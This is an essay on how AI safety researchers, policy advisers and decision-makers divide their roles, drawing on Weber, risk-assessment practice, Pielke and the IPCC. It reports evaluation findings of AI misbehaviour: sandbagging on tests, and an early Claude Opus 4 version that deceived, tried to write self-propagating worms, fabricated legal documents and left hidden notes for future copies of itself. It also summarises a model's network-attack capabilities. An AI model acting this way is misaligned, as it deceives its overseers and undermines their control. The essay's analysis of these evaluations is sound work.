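# The division of labour between technical AI safety researchers, policy advisers and those who set policy

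## What does it mean to advise on AI safety without setting policy?

People who advise on AI safety tell decision-makers what AI systems can do, how those systems fail and which precautions reduce the danger. The decision-makers may be ministers, legislators or regulators, or the executives and board of a company that builds AI. Few advisers can make the decision themselves. Some also decline to recommend one, and large international bodies have made this a rule. The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started an international scientific report on AI, whose second edition came out in February 2026. In that edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems with guidance from over 100 experts, and state that they make no specific policy recommendations. The UN General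 Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel on AI and require it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which must address the questions decision-makers face without telling them which policy to adopt.

To judge whether such restraint is possible, or wise, one first has to know what the adviser is holding back.

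### Assessment, recommendation and decision

An assessment describes what is true, what may happen and how sure the assessor is, without saying what anyone should do. A recommendation proposes that a decision-maker choose a particular course of action. A decision commits an organisation or a state to a course of action, and only someone with the authority to make that commitment can make the decision.

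Much of what advisers say is conditional advice, which fits neither of the first two definitions neatly. An adviser who says "If you want this result, that measure will not produce it" is doing more than describing the situation, but leaves open whether the listener should want the result. Any advisory system that avoids recommendations relies heavily on advice of this kind.

### Who knows what

Technical safety researchers study the capabilities, failures and safeguards of AI systems. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and Bucknall (2024) write that researchers can serve policy by identifying where intervention is needed, assessing whether a proposed action would work, and designing ways to enforce it or reward compliance. For example, several governance schemes have rules that apply only to models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) trained with more than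 a certain amount of computing power. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more computing power each time it answers a question. A threshold on training alone may therefore miss some capable systems, a gap that a legislator is unlikely to notice without help.

How much a researcher knows about a model depends heavily on where they work. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. An academic and a company employee with the same training may therefore be in very different positions to assess the same model.

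A policy adviser uses technical findings to set out options and their consequences for a decision-maker, but has no authority to choose among them. The adviser contributes knowledge of institutions, such as which agency has the legal power to act, what a measure would cost and who would resist it. *Techies Wanted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that encourages people with technical backgrounds to work on AI policy, describes congressional staff who each cover several areas of legislation, brief members who divide their attention among many issues, and draft the bills. Researchers at think tanks and specialist AI policy organisations do related work, such as working out which part of government could carry out a proposal. According to the post, policymakers often adopt think-tank ideas with little modification, in which case people with no vote on a policy may write most of it.

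The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to set the policy. Ministers and chief executives usually know less about AI than their advisers do, but more about the concerns that compete with it, such as the budget, other risks, earlier promises, and what voters or shareholders will accept. Deciding how much risk to accept in return for a benefit also takes more than knowledge, because it depends on what the decision-maker is willing to bear. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of publishing the inner workings of less capable models may outweigh the added risk, depending on the decision-makers' risk tolerance.

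One person often holds two of these roles, partly because people who understand the technology are scarce in policy work. *Techies Wanted* notes that staff with technical backgrounds are uncommon in Congress and that many think tanks struggle to hire them. A staffer who can read a test report will end up both explaining it and drafting policy options. The post's list of corporate policy work also includes both advising a company's leaders on risks and shaping its rules for releasing models. At a small firm, the chief executive may also be a researcher and so hold all three roles.

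It is not improper for researchers to make recommendations as well as report findings, but doing both makes their advice harder to interpret. When the person who ran the test says "the model helped novices" and then "we shouldn't ship it", listeners may trust the second statement as much as the first, although the test supports only the first. It is safer to apply the definitions to statements than to job titles, since a researcher who says "you should delay" has made a recommendation.

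### An example: release now, or wait three months

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to release it next week. Its researchers have run capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do, especially anything that could cause serious harm. In one test, volunteers without specialist training worked through a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Those who had the model's help got noticeably further than those who had only a search engine. The company can release the model as planned with its existing safeguards, or delay it for three months to build and test stronger ones.

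A developer who holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and customers go without any benefits the model would have brought in the meantime. The case is invented but plausible. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

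Evaluations typically produce findings like "could not rule out". The stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Good scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. So the researchers in the example have learned something real about their model, but not how many people, if any, would come to harm.

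The company also has a safety framework, its published rules on which findings about a model call for which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025. They usually take an if-then form, in which the company commits to measures such as restricting access to a model or strengthening its security if the model reaches a certain capability threshold. Company leaders thus make part of the decision in advance and leave the researchers to report whether the condition holds. Suppose this company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "substantial" help. The staff agree on what happened in the test but disagree about whether the help was substantial, so someone still has to decide whether the framework requires the stronger safeguards.

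Finally, the company hires a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR and Apollo Research are real examples. The evaluator repeats the test and gets a similar result. Here is that result in four forms.

- Assessment: "Novices with the model got further through the stand-in task than novices without it. We think it would probably help in a real attempt too, but our task left out steps that need practical skill, and nobody has yet tested the stronger safeguards."
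- Conditional advice: "If you want novices to get no more help from this model than from a search engine, releasing it now will not achieve that. A three-month delay probably will, provided the new safeguards hold up under testing."
- Recommendation: "You should delay the release by three months."
- Decision: "We will delay the release by three months."

Conditional advice combines a goal with a prediction of how well each option would serve it. The evaluator need not share the goal. Anyone can dispute the advice on factual grounds, for instance by showing that attackers would get round the new safeguards within a day.

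In making the recommendation, the evaluator also claims that keeping this help from novices for three months matters more than the lost sales, the competitor's head start and the benefits to ordinary users. The test cannot establish that. A colleague who accepts the whole assessment might recommend immediate release with close monitoring, because she thinks few people would misuse the model or because rival products already offer similar help. Another might want the company to scrap the model.

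The decision has almost the same wording as the recommendation, but only the decision makes engineers stop work on the launch and the sales team call its customers. The evaluator doesn't have the authority to make it. The chief executive can make it by following the recommendation, or for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing capacity. She can also read the same paper and decide the opposite.

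Conditional advice is hard to distinguish from a recommendation when the condition names a goal that nobody would reject. Bengio and colleagues write that, "to avoid catastrophic harm", developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) "should not release models without evaluating risks". The sentence is conditional, but no developer would reject the goal of avoiding catastrophic harm, so most readers will take it as plain advice to test before release. The advice is mild, but it suggests that conditional phrasing alone does not keep an adviser neutral. The condition also has to name something about which the listener could reasonably choose otherwise. The search-engine standard in the example does this, because a company might well accept a little more risk than that standard allows.

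### Lacking authority and declining to prescribe

"We don't set policy" can mean that the speaker has no authority to decide or that the speaker makes no recommendation, and neither implies the other. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the new body, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was "not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. This ruled out authority over releases but left open whether the institute's staff might advise a developer to wait. Conversely, a chief executive with full authority over a release can circulate a paper that contains only findings and withhold her own view until the meeting.

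Apollo Research's work for Anthropic in 2025 is a clear example of giving advice without the authority to make the decision. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had contracted Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. It published Apollo's summary in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety properties. Apollo's researchers found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model they had studied. They saw it try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though they thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. They did not believe it was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm while scheming. In addition to this assessment, they advised against deploying the model "either internally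 or externally" because it schemed and deceived at such high rates when deception was useful.

Apollo had just said that the model probably could not cause a catastrophe, so the advice must have rested on a further judgement that this much deception was unacceptable in a deployed system even without catastrophic capability. That judgement is easy to miss, and many people would agree with it, but it is not a test result.

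Anthropic's reply mostly assessed the findings. It wrote that they largely matched its own, and it called the increase in such behaviour over an earlier model highly concerning. It attributed the results largely, though not entirely, to the tested version's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a flaw that Anthropic had not yet fixed. Most of Apollo's tests had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, but believed from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Apollo's advice concerned an early version that Anthropic went on to change, so Anthropic did not quite overrule its evaluator, though Fortune (2025) could give that impression because it reported the advice and the release together. Anthropic judged the changes sufficient without a repeat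 of the outside tests, which Apollo had no power to insist on.

### Facts that move policy by themselves

An adviser can influence policy without having authority or recommending anything. *Techies Wanted* relays an anecdote about an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model (training it further on additional data to adapt it to some purpose) takes only a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to support restricting the open release of certain models.

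This anecdote is weak evidence, because the writer heard it secondhand, names nobody and hedges it with "apparently", in a post meant to persuade technical people that policy needs them. But the policymaker's reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Somebody who assumes that altering one costs a similar amount will conclude that only rich organisations could strip the safeguards from a model they had downloaded, and that publishing it adds little danger. If altering it costs a small fraction of that, many more people could do it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The policymaker presumably wanted to prevent misuse all along. Correcting one belief about costs led them to support a restriction without anyone having to recommend it.

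Ministers with different priorities can respond differently to the same fact. Bengio and colleagues note that open release lets developers adapt models to under-resourced minority languages, outside researchers look for flaws, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Adapting models to these languages is affordable partly because fine-tuning is cheap, so a minister who cared most about access for poorer countries might become keener on open models after hearing how little fine-tuning costs. An adviser who knows what each minister wants can therefore guess fairly well how the news will affect the policy before deciding whether to mention it.

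## Which models of expert advice support this role?

The idea that an adviser can inform a choice without making it is more than a century old. Several institutions have tried to apply it, with mixed results.

### Science and the choice of ends

The sociologist Max Weber gave the idea its classic form when he and two colleagues became editors of a German journal of social science. The journal published criticism of legislation but claimed to use only scientific methods, and the new editors had to explain how it could do both. Weber's *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) lists what science can do for someone who has to act. Researchers can work out which means would achieve a given end, and how likely they are to succeed. If no available means would work, researchers can criticize the end on that ground. They can trace the side effects of a measure, so that the person knows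 what else he values he would have to give up to reach the goal. They can also test whether his goals are consistent with one another, and identify the standards behind them, which he may never have put into words. It is then up to him to weigh the values and choose among them.

In the case of the company that must either release its model next week or wait three months, an adviser who kept to Weber's list could tell the chief executive that, with the present safeguards, she cannot achieve both of her stated aims, an immediate launch and no extra help for novices. He could estimate the sales that a delay would lose. If she once held back an earlier model over a smaller risk, he could remind her of it and ask which standard she means to apply now. He could do all of this, even if she found it unwelcome, without telling her what to do.

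Weber had two reasons for stopping there in *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture. The first was that students had to attend a professor's course for the sake of their careers and sat in silence while he spoke, so a professor who preached politics from the platform faced no opponent. He was free to say the same things in the press or at a public meeting, where others could answer him. The second, deeper reason was that ultimate values conflict and no evidence can settle which should win. The first reason can also apply to advisers, because a minister who is free to argue back but cannot follow the technical argument is nearly as silent as the students were.

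Weber made an exception for cases where the end is settled and only the means are in question, as is usual in engineering. Much technical safety work fits this description. For example, a company may have decided that its model must refuse a certain class of requests and want to know which filter works best. Weber also warned, in the 1904 essay, about goals that only look settled. Factory inspection and poor relief seemed to his contemporaries to raise purely technical questions, but their agreement ended once discussion moved to social policy more generally. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help people make weapons, but they disagree about how much legitimate biology it should refuse to discuss as a precaution.

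Hammersley (2017) acknowledges that social scientists now widely reject Weber's demand for value neutrality, but he thinks the demand is mostly sound and the objections mostly misconceived. Weber himself accepted that values direct what scholars study, and that scholars' hopes had influenced even their claims about cause and effect. He thought that a teacher who lets his sympathies into a lecture has made a mistake, but that such mistakes no more refute the duty to try to keep them out than errors of fact refute the duty to look for the truth.

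That reply works against the objection that experts always fall short, but less well against the objection that experts often cannot state the facts at all without first making a choice that the evidence leaves open. Regulators of toxic chemicals had to make such choices all the time.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

In the 1970s the United States passed many new laws on health and the environment, while better instruments detected suspect chemicals at lower and lower concentrations. The evidence against a few, such as asbestos, was clear, but for many more it was thin and indirect. Scientists, industry and public-interest groups all began to attack the procedures agencies used to estimate risks. Congress ordered a study of whether to take risk estimation away from the agencies that wrote the rules. A committee of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy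 of Sciences, wrote the resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), widely known as the Red Book.

The committee divided the work behind a regulation into two parts. In risk assessment, analysts use the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. In risk management, officials consider that assessment along with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns, then choose among the policy options.

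- Hazard identification: does the substance cause the illness?
- Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of illness change with the size of the exposure?
- Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people encounter, before or after any controls?
- Risk characterization: what kind of risk do people face, how large is it, and how uncertain is the estimate?

An invented example shows how the steps combine. Rats given large doses of a solvent develop tumours, and the assessors conclude that it probably causes cancer in people too. They have no data on small doses, so they draw a straight line from the high-dose results down to zero. At the concentration typical of household air, the line gives an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. Two million people live with that concentration, so the assessors report 2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 extra cancers and say how far off this estimate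 might be.

The estimate depends heavily on the straight line. If the body can repair the damage from small doses, the true curve may stay at zero up to some threshold, and the same rat data would then imply no extra cancers. Better evidence might one day decide between the two curves, but the agency needs an estimate now. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", accepted that they may involve policy as well as science, and wanted agencies to keep them distinct from the broader social and economic choices of risk management. The Red Book left some policy choices within the scientific work and asked agencies to label them, though people often cite it for separating science from policy.

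They also wanted agencies to make these choices in advance by writing inference guidelines, which are rules for bridging particular gaps in the data, such as which curve to use at low doses. A later National Academies report explained that without such rules, individual assessors decide each case at their own discretion or under the influence of managers who already know whether they want to regulate. AI companies could write similar guidelines. In the release example, the staff could have agreed before the test how large a lead over the search-engine group would count as "substantial" help, and how to allow for the practical steps that the task left out.

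Although the committee distinguished assessment from management, it advised against assigning them to separate agencies. It thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, which no reorganisation would improve. Assessors and managers also need to talk to each other. For example, an assessor cannot estimate exposure under a new control until a manager has said which controls are under consideration. A separate body would also be less responsive to regulators who needed particular reports by set dates. The committee compared four agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration, and found no clear advantage in any structure, though it admitted that the agencies differed too much for easy comparison. Separation would certainly disrupt their work, and the benefits were doubtful. The committee therefore asked for a clear conceptual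 distinction between assessment and management, written assessments that give the basis for each inference, and review by independent scientists.

The scheme lasted. EPA reports in its own history of the subject that it has followed the Red Book's principles ever since, and in 1984 it published a framework for assessing and managing risk. The National Research Council printed the book for the thirteenth time in October 1996. By then, another of the Council's committees had concluded that regulators often assessed the wrong thing.

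### Getting the right science

In its opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) rejects as "seriously deficient" the view that risk characterization is a summary experts write once the science is finished. It argues that getting the science right is not enough if it is the wrong science for the decision.

Dioxin was one of the committee's examples, and estimates of its danger depended on the same choice of curve as those for the invented solvent. Under the straight-line assumption, existing data implied that one form of dioxin was among the most carcinogenic of all chemicals, while under another hypothesis the same data implied that it was much less dangerous. In 1994 EPA completed a $6 million reassessment, with a 96-page characterization that drew on an estimated $1 billion of research. The reassessment did not settle the question,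 and the committee doubted that settling it would have helped very much. Officials deciding whether to allow an incinerator have to consider many chemicals besides dioxin and many harms besides cancer, and the neighbours may care most about whether it is fair to put another toxic site in a district that already has several.

Something similar happened at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury nuclear waste. Researchers spent billions of dollars studying the risk of leaks from such sites. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century, and nobody had made a convincing case that the country needed a permanent repository yet. Opponents also asked why a region with no nuclear power plants, which already hosted the nation's nuclear testing, should take the waste. Even a perfect estimate of leakage would not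 have settled whether the country needed the repository yet or why that region should host it.

The dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, was partly about timing. The authorities put off the definitive risk analysis until test burns, and some residents feared that by then too much money would have been spent on the plant for the government to refuse it, whatever the analysis found. A company that first tests a model for dangerous capabilities a week before launch invites a similar suspicion that it is too committed to the launch to act on the results.

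The committee's remedy was to involve the people affected from the beginning. It described an "analytic-deliberative process", in which officials, specialists and affected parties together decide what the problem is and which outcomes to study. They also discuss which assumptions to use where data are lacking. The 1983 committee would have left that choice to guidelines drafted by an expert board. *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the book's closing chapter, adds that some groups would need money or technical help to take part, and that routine decisions could follow a simpler standard procedure. Analysts would still need protection from political pressure over their findings. The deliberation was meant to take place before an agency proposed anything and to improve everyone's understanding of the risk, but officials would still choose the policy.

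Avoiding recommendations is not enough to keep an adviser neutral, because choosing which question to study can also steer the decision. However, the evidence that deliberation works was weaker than the argument for it. The committee conceded that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the examples it offered to practitioners, and that the process had no clear definition of success. In one of its more encouraging cases, more than 100 scientists considered how to manage the water around the Everglades in Florida. They started with the condition people wanted the ecosystem to be in, worked out which strategies were consistent with it, and came up with options that nobody had considered before.

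### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. includes inventing options in the honest broker's job. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists can choose whether and how to engage in politics. He describes four idealised roles, based on the combinations of two views of science and two views of democracy.

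On the linear view of science, knowledge has to come before action and should sometimes compel a particular policy. On the stakeholder view, policy-relevant science involves values, and the people who will use it should have some influence on how researchers produce it. Pielke names his two views of democracy after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the first, democracy is a contest between interest groups, and scientists, like anybody else, may lend their knowledge to one of them. In the second, the public can choose well only if experts and leaders first set out the alternatives.

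| | Linear view of science | Stakeholder view of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: competing interests** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: choice among alternatives** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Pielke explains the roles through a story about a visitor who asks where to eat, retold in an American Scientist review (2008). The pure scientist describes the characteristics of a healthy diet. The science arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and the honest broker provides information on all the restaurants. In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, Pielke had the advocate recommend McDonald's, which left the visitor wondering whether the advocate owned shares in the company or had a nephew working there.

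In the release example, the pure scientist would publish a paper on how models acquire biological knowledge. The arbiter would answer the chief executive's question about whether this model helps novices more than a search engine does. The advocate would press for a three-month delay. The honest broker would point out that the chief executive has more than two options, since she could also release the model to vetted customers first, or launch on time with its answers on biology restricted.

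Which role suits an expert depends on the dispute. If fifty people in a hall hear that a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so they need to know when and where it will strike. If the same fifty disagree about whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of research will bring them together. Pielke thinks that scientists do damage when they treat a dispute like the one over abortion as if it were like the tornado. People then present their political preferences as arguments about the science, which politicises the science and makes the political dispute no easier to resolve.

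An expert who does this deliberately is a stealth issue advocate. In a later essay, Pielke says such a person hides advocacy behind a façade of science, usually by posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. He has no objection to open advocacy, which he calls fundamental to a healthy democracy. Weber had criticised the same practice, telling his audience that letting "the facts speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to put over a political position.

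Slanted advice is hard to detect. Suppose a researcher who wants a model's release delayed reports, truthfully, that her tests "could not rule out" serious help to novices. A colleague with no view on the release might use the same words. But the researcher may have left out a second test in which the model gave novices almost no help, and her listener would have to know about that test to notice. Such omissions would be easier to spot if evaluators published in advance what they would test and report.

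Pielke recommends committees as an answer to individual bias, because he thinks it is very hard for one person to act as an arbiter or an honest broker, especially on a divisive issue. But even a committee cannot simply list every option, because the order in which it presents them can affect the choice. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers what they could do and leaves them to choose. A website with 400 flights still has to put one at the top of the page, and many customers will not look much further.

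The *American Scientist* reviewer had more fundamental objections. The line between the two kinds of dispute moves as knowledge grows, so a scientist cannot always tell which kind she is in. Burning large amounts of carbon was once a matter of lifestyle, but climate research has changed how people judge it. The reviewer also argued that the public does not always gain from a wider choice, citing Britain's Warnock report of 1984 on embryo research. The report proposed letting scientists experiment, under state regulation, on embryos up to 14 days old but no older. By narrowing the options, the inquiry produced a boundary that most politicians could accept. This is a good counterexample to any rule that experts should always widen the choice, but it was hardly a case of scientists exceeding their brief, since the government had asked for recommendations and a philosopher chaired the inquiry.

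In an interview for ALLEA's *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping* (2022), Pielke gave vaccine approval committees as an example of good advice. They recommend for or against approval, and can do so without much controversy because their mandate already specifies what to look for. This matches Weber's exception and suggests that a body can safely recommend if someone with authority has first set the standard and most people accept it. Few decisions about advanced AI have such a standard yet.

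### An office that offered options

For two decades the US Congress had its own honest broker, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the consequences of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Congressional committees requested the studies. For each one, the office recruited an advisory panel with members from opposing camps and sent drafts to outside reviewers. Its reports typically ended with options for Congress and the likely advantages and drawbacks of each, and did not recommend one.

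The office sometimes came close to recommending policy. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was so remote that it should not serve as the basis of national policy. Supporters of the programme were furious. Carter did not tell Congress to cancel the programme, and his conclusion left room for a less ambitious system, but it ruled out the goal the president had described to the public. Weber would have allowed this, because he considered it legitimate to criticise a goal by showing that no available means will achieve it.

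*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, attributes the neutrality of the Office of Technology Assessment to the structure of Congress rather than to unusually scrupulous staff. Congress spreads power over many committees and two parties, any of which might control the office's budget next year. An agency in that position makes enemies whenever it takes a side, so it protects itself by being useful to everybody. Experts who work for a president do better by helping him get what he wants, because they answer only to him. If Bimber is right, safety researchers who report to one chief executive will find it harder to stay neutral than researchers who serve a hundred governments, however honest both groups are.

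The strategy did not save the office, which cost about $20 million a year and closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994, promised to cut spending, and wanted to start with Congress itself. Bimber thought the office closed because the new leaders needed a visible sacrifice and because it had served committees, whose senior members valued it, more than the ordinary members whose votes would decide, not as a punishment for bias. A Republican congressman, Amo Houghton, led the attempt to rescue it.

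Neutral advisory agencies can survive in politics. The Congressional Budget Office makes no policy recommendations, and it survived when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed. The General Accounting Office, which made recommendations all the time, also survived, though it took a much larger cut in dollars. Whether an agency recommended policies does not explain which one closed. Congress needs the budget office's cost estimates before it can pass a bill, whereas members could legislate on technology without reading an assessment. The closure does show that being acceptable to everyone is a weak defence when money is short, since many members thought well of OTA but few had a reason to fight for it.

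### Approval line by line

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research, and it answers to far more overseers than any office of Congress does. Its principles require reports to be neutral with respect to policy, though they may deal objectively with the scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that matter for particular policies. The IPCC usually summarises this by calling its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the UN has since used almost the same wording for its scientific panel on AI.

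The IPCC puts this rule into practice when it summarises its reports. Scientists write each report, which may run to well over a thousand pages, and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet for several days and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can object to any wording that misrepresents the underlying chapters. If the procedure works as intended, these objections stop governments from adding false statements to the summary, though governments can still keep true ones out.

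In April 2014, government delegates met in Berlin to approve the Summary for Policymakers of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report on how to reduce emissions. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising fast in the upper-middle-income group. Several governments objected, and the delegates removed the figures. They also removed much of the text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on that subject, protested in an open letter that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better title. The deleted material stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which far fewer people read.

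The delegates were right that the choice of categories mattered politically, although the scientists could correctly say that the figures contained no recommendations. Governments were preparing to negotiate a climate agreement in Paris the following year, and one of the hardest questions was how to divide the effort between richer and poorer countries. A chart that sorts countries by income draws attention to one answer. Charts of emissions per person, or of total emissions since 1850, would also have been accurate but would have drawn attention to other answers. Deleting the charts was still a poor response, because readers of the summary lost the information when they could have had several versions of it.

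Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dismiss the findings later, because it has accepted every sentence of the summary. But it also lets any determined government weaken or delay a sentence it dislikes.

Stavins thought that governments had too much influence over what counted as neutral at the IPCC, whereas Pielke thinks that the panel's authors do, and both could be right. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke accuses the panel of stealth issue advocacy because its authors slip assumptions into analysis that they present as neutral.

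### Maps of alternative policies

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer had co-chaired the working group whose summary caused the trouble in Berlin. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), he and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a different way to handle values. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argued that people cannot judge an end sensibly until they have seen what it takes to reach it, and that people often revise the end once they find out. They therefore rejected the model in which politicians choose the ends and scientists then find the means.

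Assessors should therefore consult the people with a stake in the problem and then set out several policy pathways, each with its goals, measures, side effects and the values that would lead somebody to prefer it. Decision-makers and the public would compare the pathways, perhaps change their goals, and ask the assessors to explore a pathway that had not been included. Once a policy was in force, researchers would check its actual effects and correct the assessment.

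Suppose one pathway keeps warming below 2°C with huge plantations of energy crops. A minister who favoured the target may learn that the plantations would push up food prices, and decide to pay for a costlier technology or accept slightly more warming. In the older model, she would have fixed the target before learning about the food prices. Weber also wanted researchers to show people the drawbacks of pursuing their goals. Edenhofer and Kowarsch add that these drawbacks can lead people to change their goals, and that the new goals call for new research. They also want assessments to discuss disputed values, which many scientists would rather leave out.

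Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown objected in *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017) that the scientists who draw the map cannot leave all the contested choices to the people who use it. Before any map exists, scientists have to choose which models to trust, which effects to include and how much evidence is enough to report a result. Many of these choices carry inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, so they require a view about which errors would be worse. There are far too many of them to pass on to a minister, and most make sense only to a specialist. The minister therefore receives a map that already depends on many such choices, and she cannot see where they were made.

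The IPCC's 2014 report, for example, collected about 900 scenarios for reducing emissions, but most came from models that minimise the global cost of reaching a goal. Readers who cared more about which countries should pay, or about sparing poor countries a particular burden, had far fewer scenarios to compare.

Havstad and Brown have shown, I think it fair to say, that no assessor can defer every value judgement.

 

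They have not shown that a map with several pathways is no better than a single pathway. Assessors can at least identify the few assumptions that change the ranking of the pathways and redraw the map with different ones. In the release example, the options might look very different depending on whether attackers need a day or a year to get round the new safeguards. A chief executive can understand that assumption without understanding the rest of the model, and can ask to see both versions of the map.

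### The thoughtful partisan

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, would have rejected the idea of a neutral mapmaker. Dotson (2022) sets out his view in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* and prefers it to Pielke's. Lindblom argued that no analyst has the time, information or value-free standpoint to work out what serves "the public interest", so every analysis serves some interests and values more than others. He thought analysts should admit this and become thoughtful partisans, who work openly for a cause but do not distort the data or pretend that opponents have no case. Pielke's issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, whereas the thoughtful partisan looks for one that people with different aims could accept.

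This rests on a different picture of politics from the honest broker model, in which officials choose from the options an adviser presents. Lindblom saw coalitions that keep forming and breaking up. He thought that groups often find a workable policy by responding to one another's moves, without any central authority deciding on it, and he called this mutual adjustment. Dotson's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some firms had begun to phase the chemicals out under public pressure, and Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a refrigerant without them. Governments could agree on bans that had once looked too costly, largely because substitutes existed.

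The institution closest to Lindblom's model may be the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals. With a fee alone, they might hide what they use or switch to a less familiar chemical that is just as harmful. The institute's scientists help them find safer substitutes at a reasonable cost and plan how to adopt them. The institute openly favours reducing the use of toxic chemicals, and firms work with it anyway. It can make progress without first proving exactly how dangerous each chemical is, a step that often held up federal regulators.

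Dotson accepts that this approach tends to produce small steps, which is a more serious drawback for some risks than for others. Firms can replace solvents one at a time and learn from their mistakes, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model.

Defenders of the neutral adviser can accept Lindblom's point that nobody is free of values and still claim that an adviser can leave a choice open, much as a referee can apply the rules while privately hoping that one team wins. Their better argument is that the sides in the contest Lindblom wanted to rely on can be unequal. Mutual adjustment works tolerably if every side has capable analysts and access to the facts, since each will then expose what the others leave out. But Lindblom himself had argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in democratic politics. *Understanding Risk* likewise found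 that some affected groups lacked the time or technical help to take part in a decision about their own neighbourhood.

In AI the imbalance is severe, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems. A campaign group can hire a thoughtful partisan, but he cannot analyse test results he has never seen. Weber thought a teacher's first task was to make students face facts that were inconvenient for their own party, and that every party, including his own, had such facts. A partisan has little reason to volunteer them, and his opponents can raise them only if they know where to look. Pielke accepts that honest brokers can be unnecessary when advocates together cover the available choices. But where one side holds most of the evidence, someone still has to obtain it and report it to the others, including the parts that would help the side they oppose.

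## What can researchers supply without recommending a policy?

Researchers can test what an AI system does, estimate how likely it is to cause harm, compare the options and say which would serve a given goal. They can also argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and build tools that show whether people are following a rule. They can do all this without saying which policy they want, though some of it comes close to a recommendation.

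### What a system can do

A capability evaluation measures only what a system can do under the conditions of the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports one from April 2026. The institute's researchers gave this Anthropic model puzzles in which it had to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. They also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that they thought would take a person about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

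The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The researchers also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and expected it to do better with a higher cap. The lack of defenders may have made the model look more dangerous than it is, and the cap may have made it look less dangerous, but the scores alone do not show which effect is larger.

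The institute ended with advice to potential victims, such as installing security updates and keeping logs. It did not say whether Anthropic should release the model.

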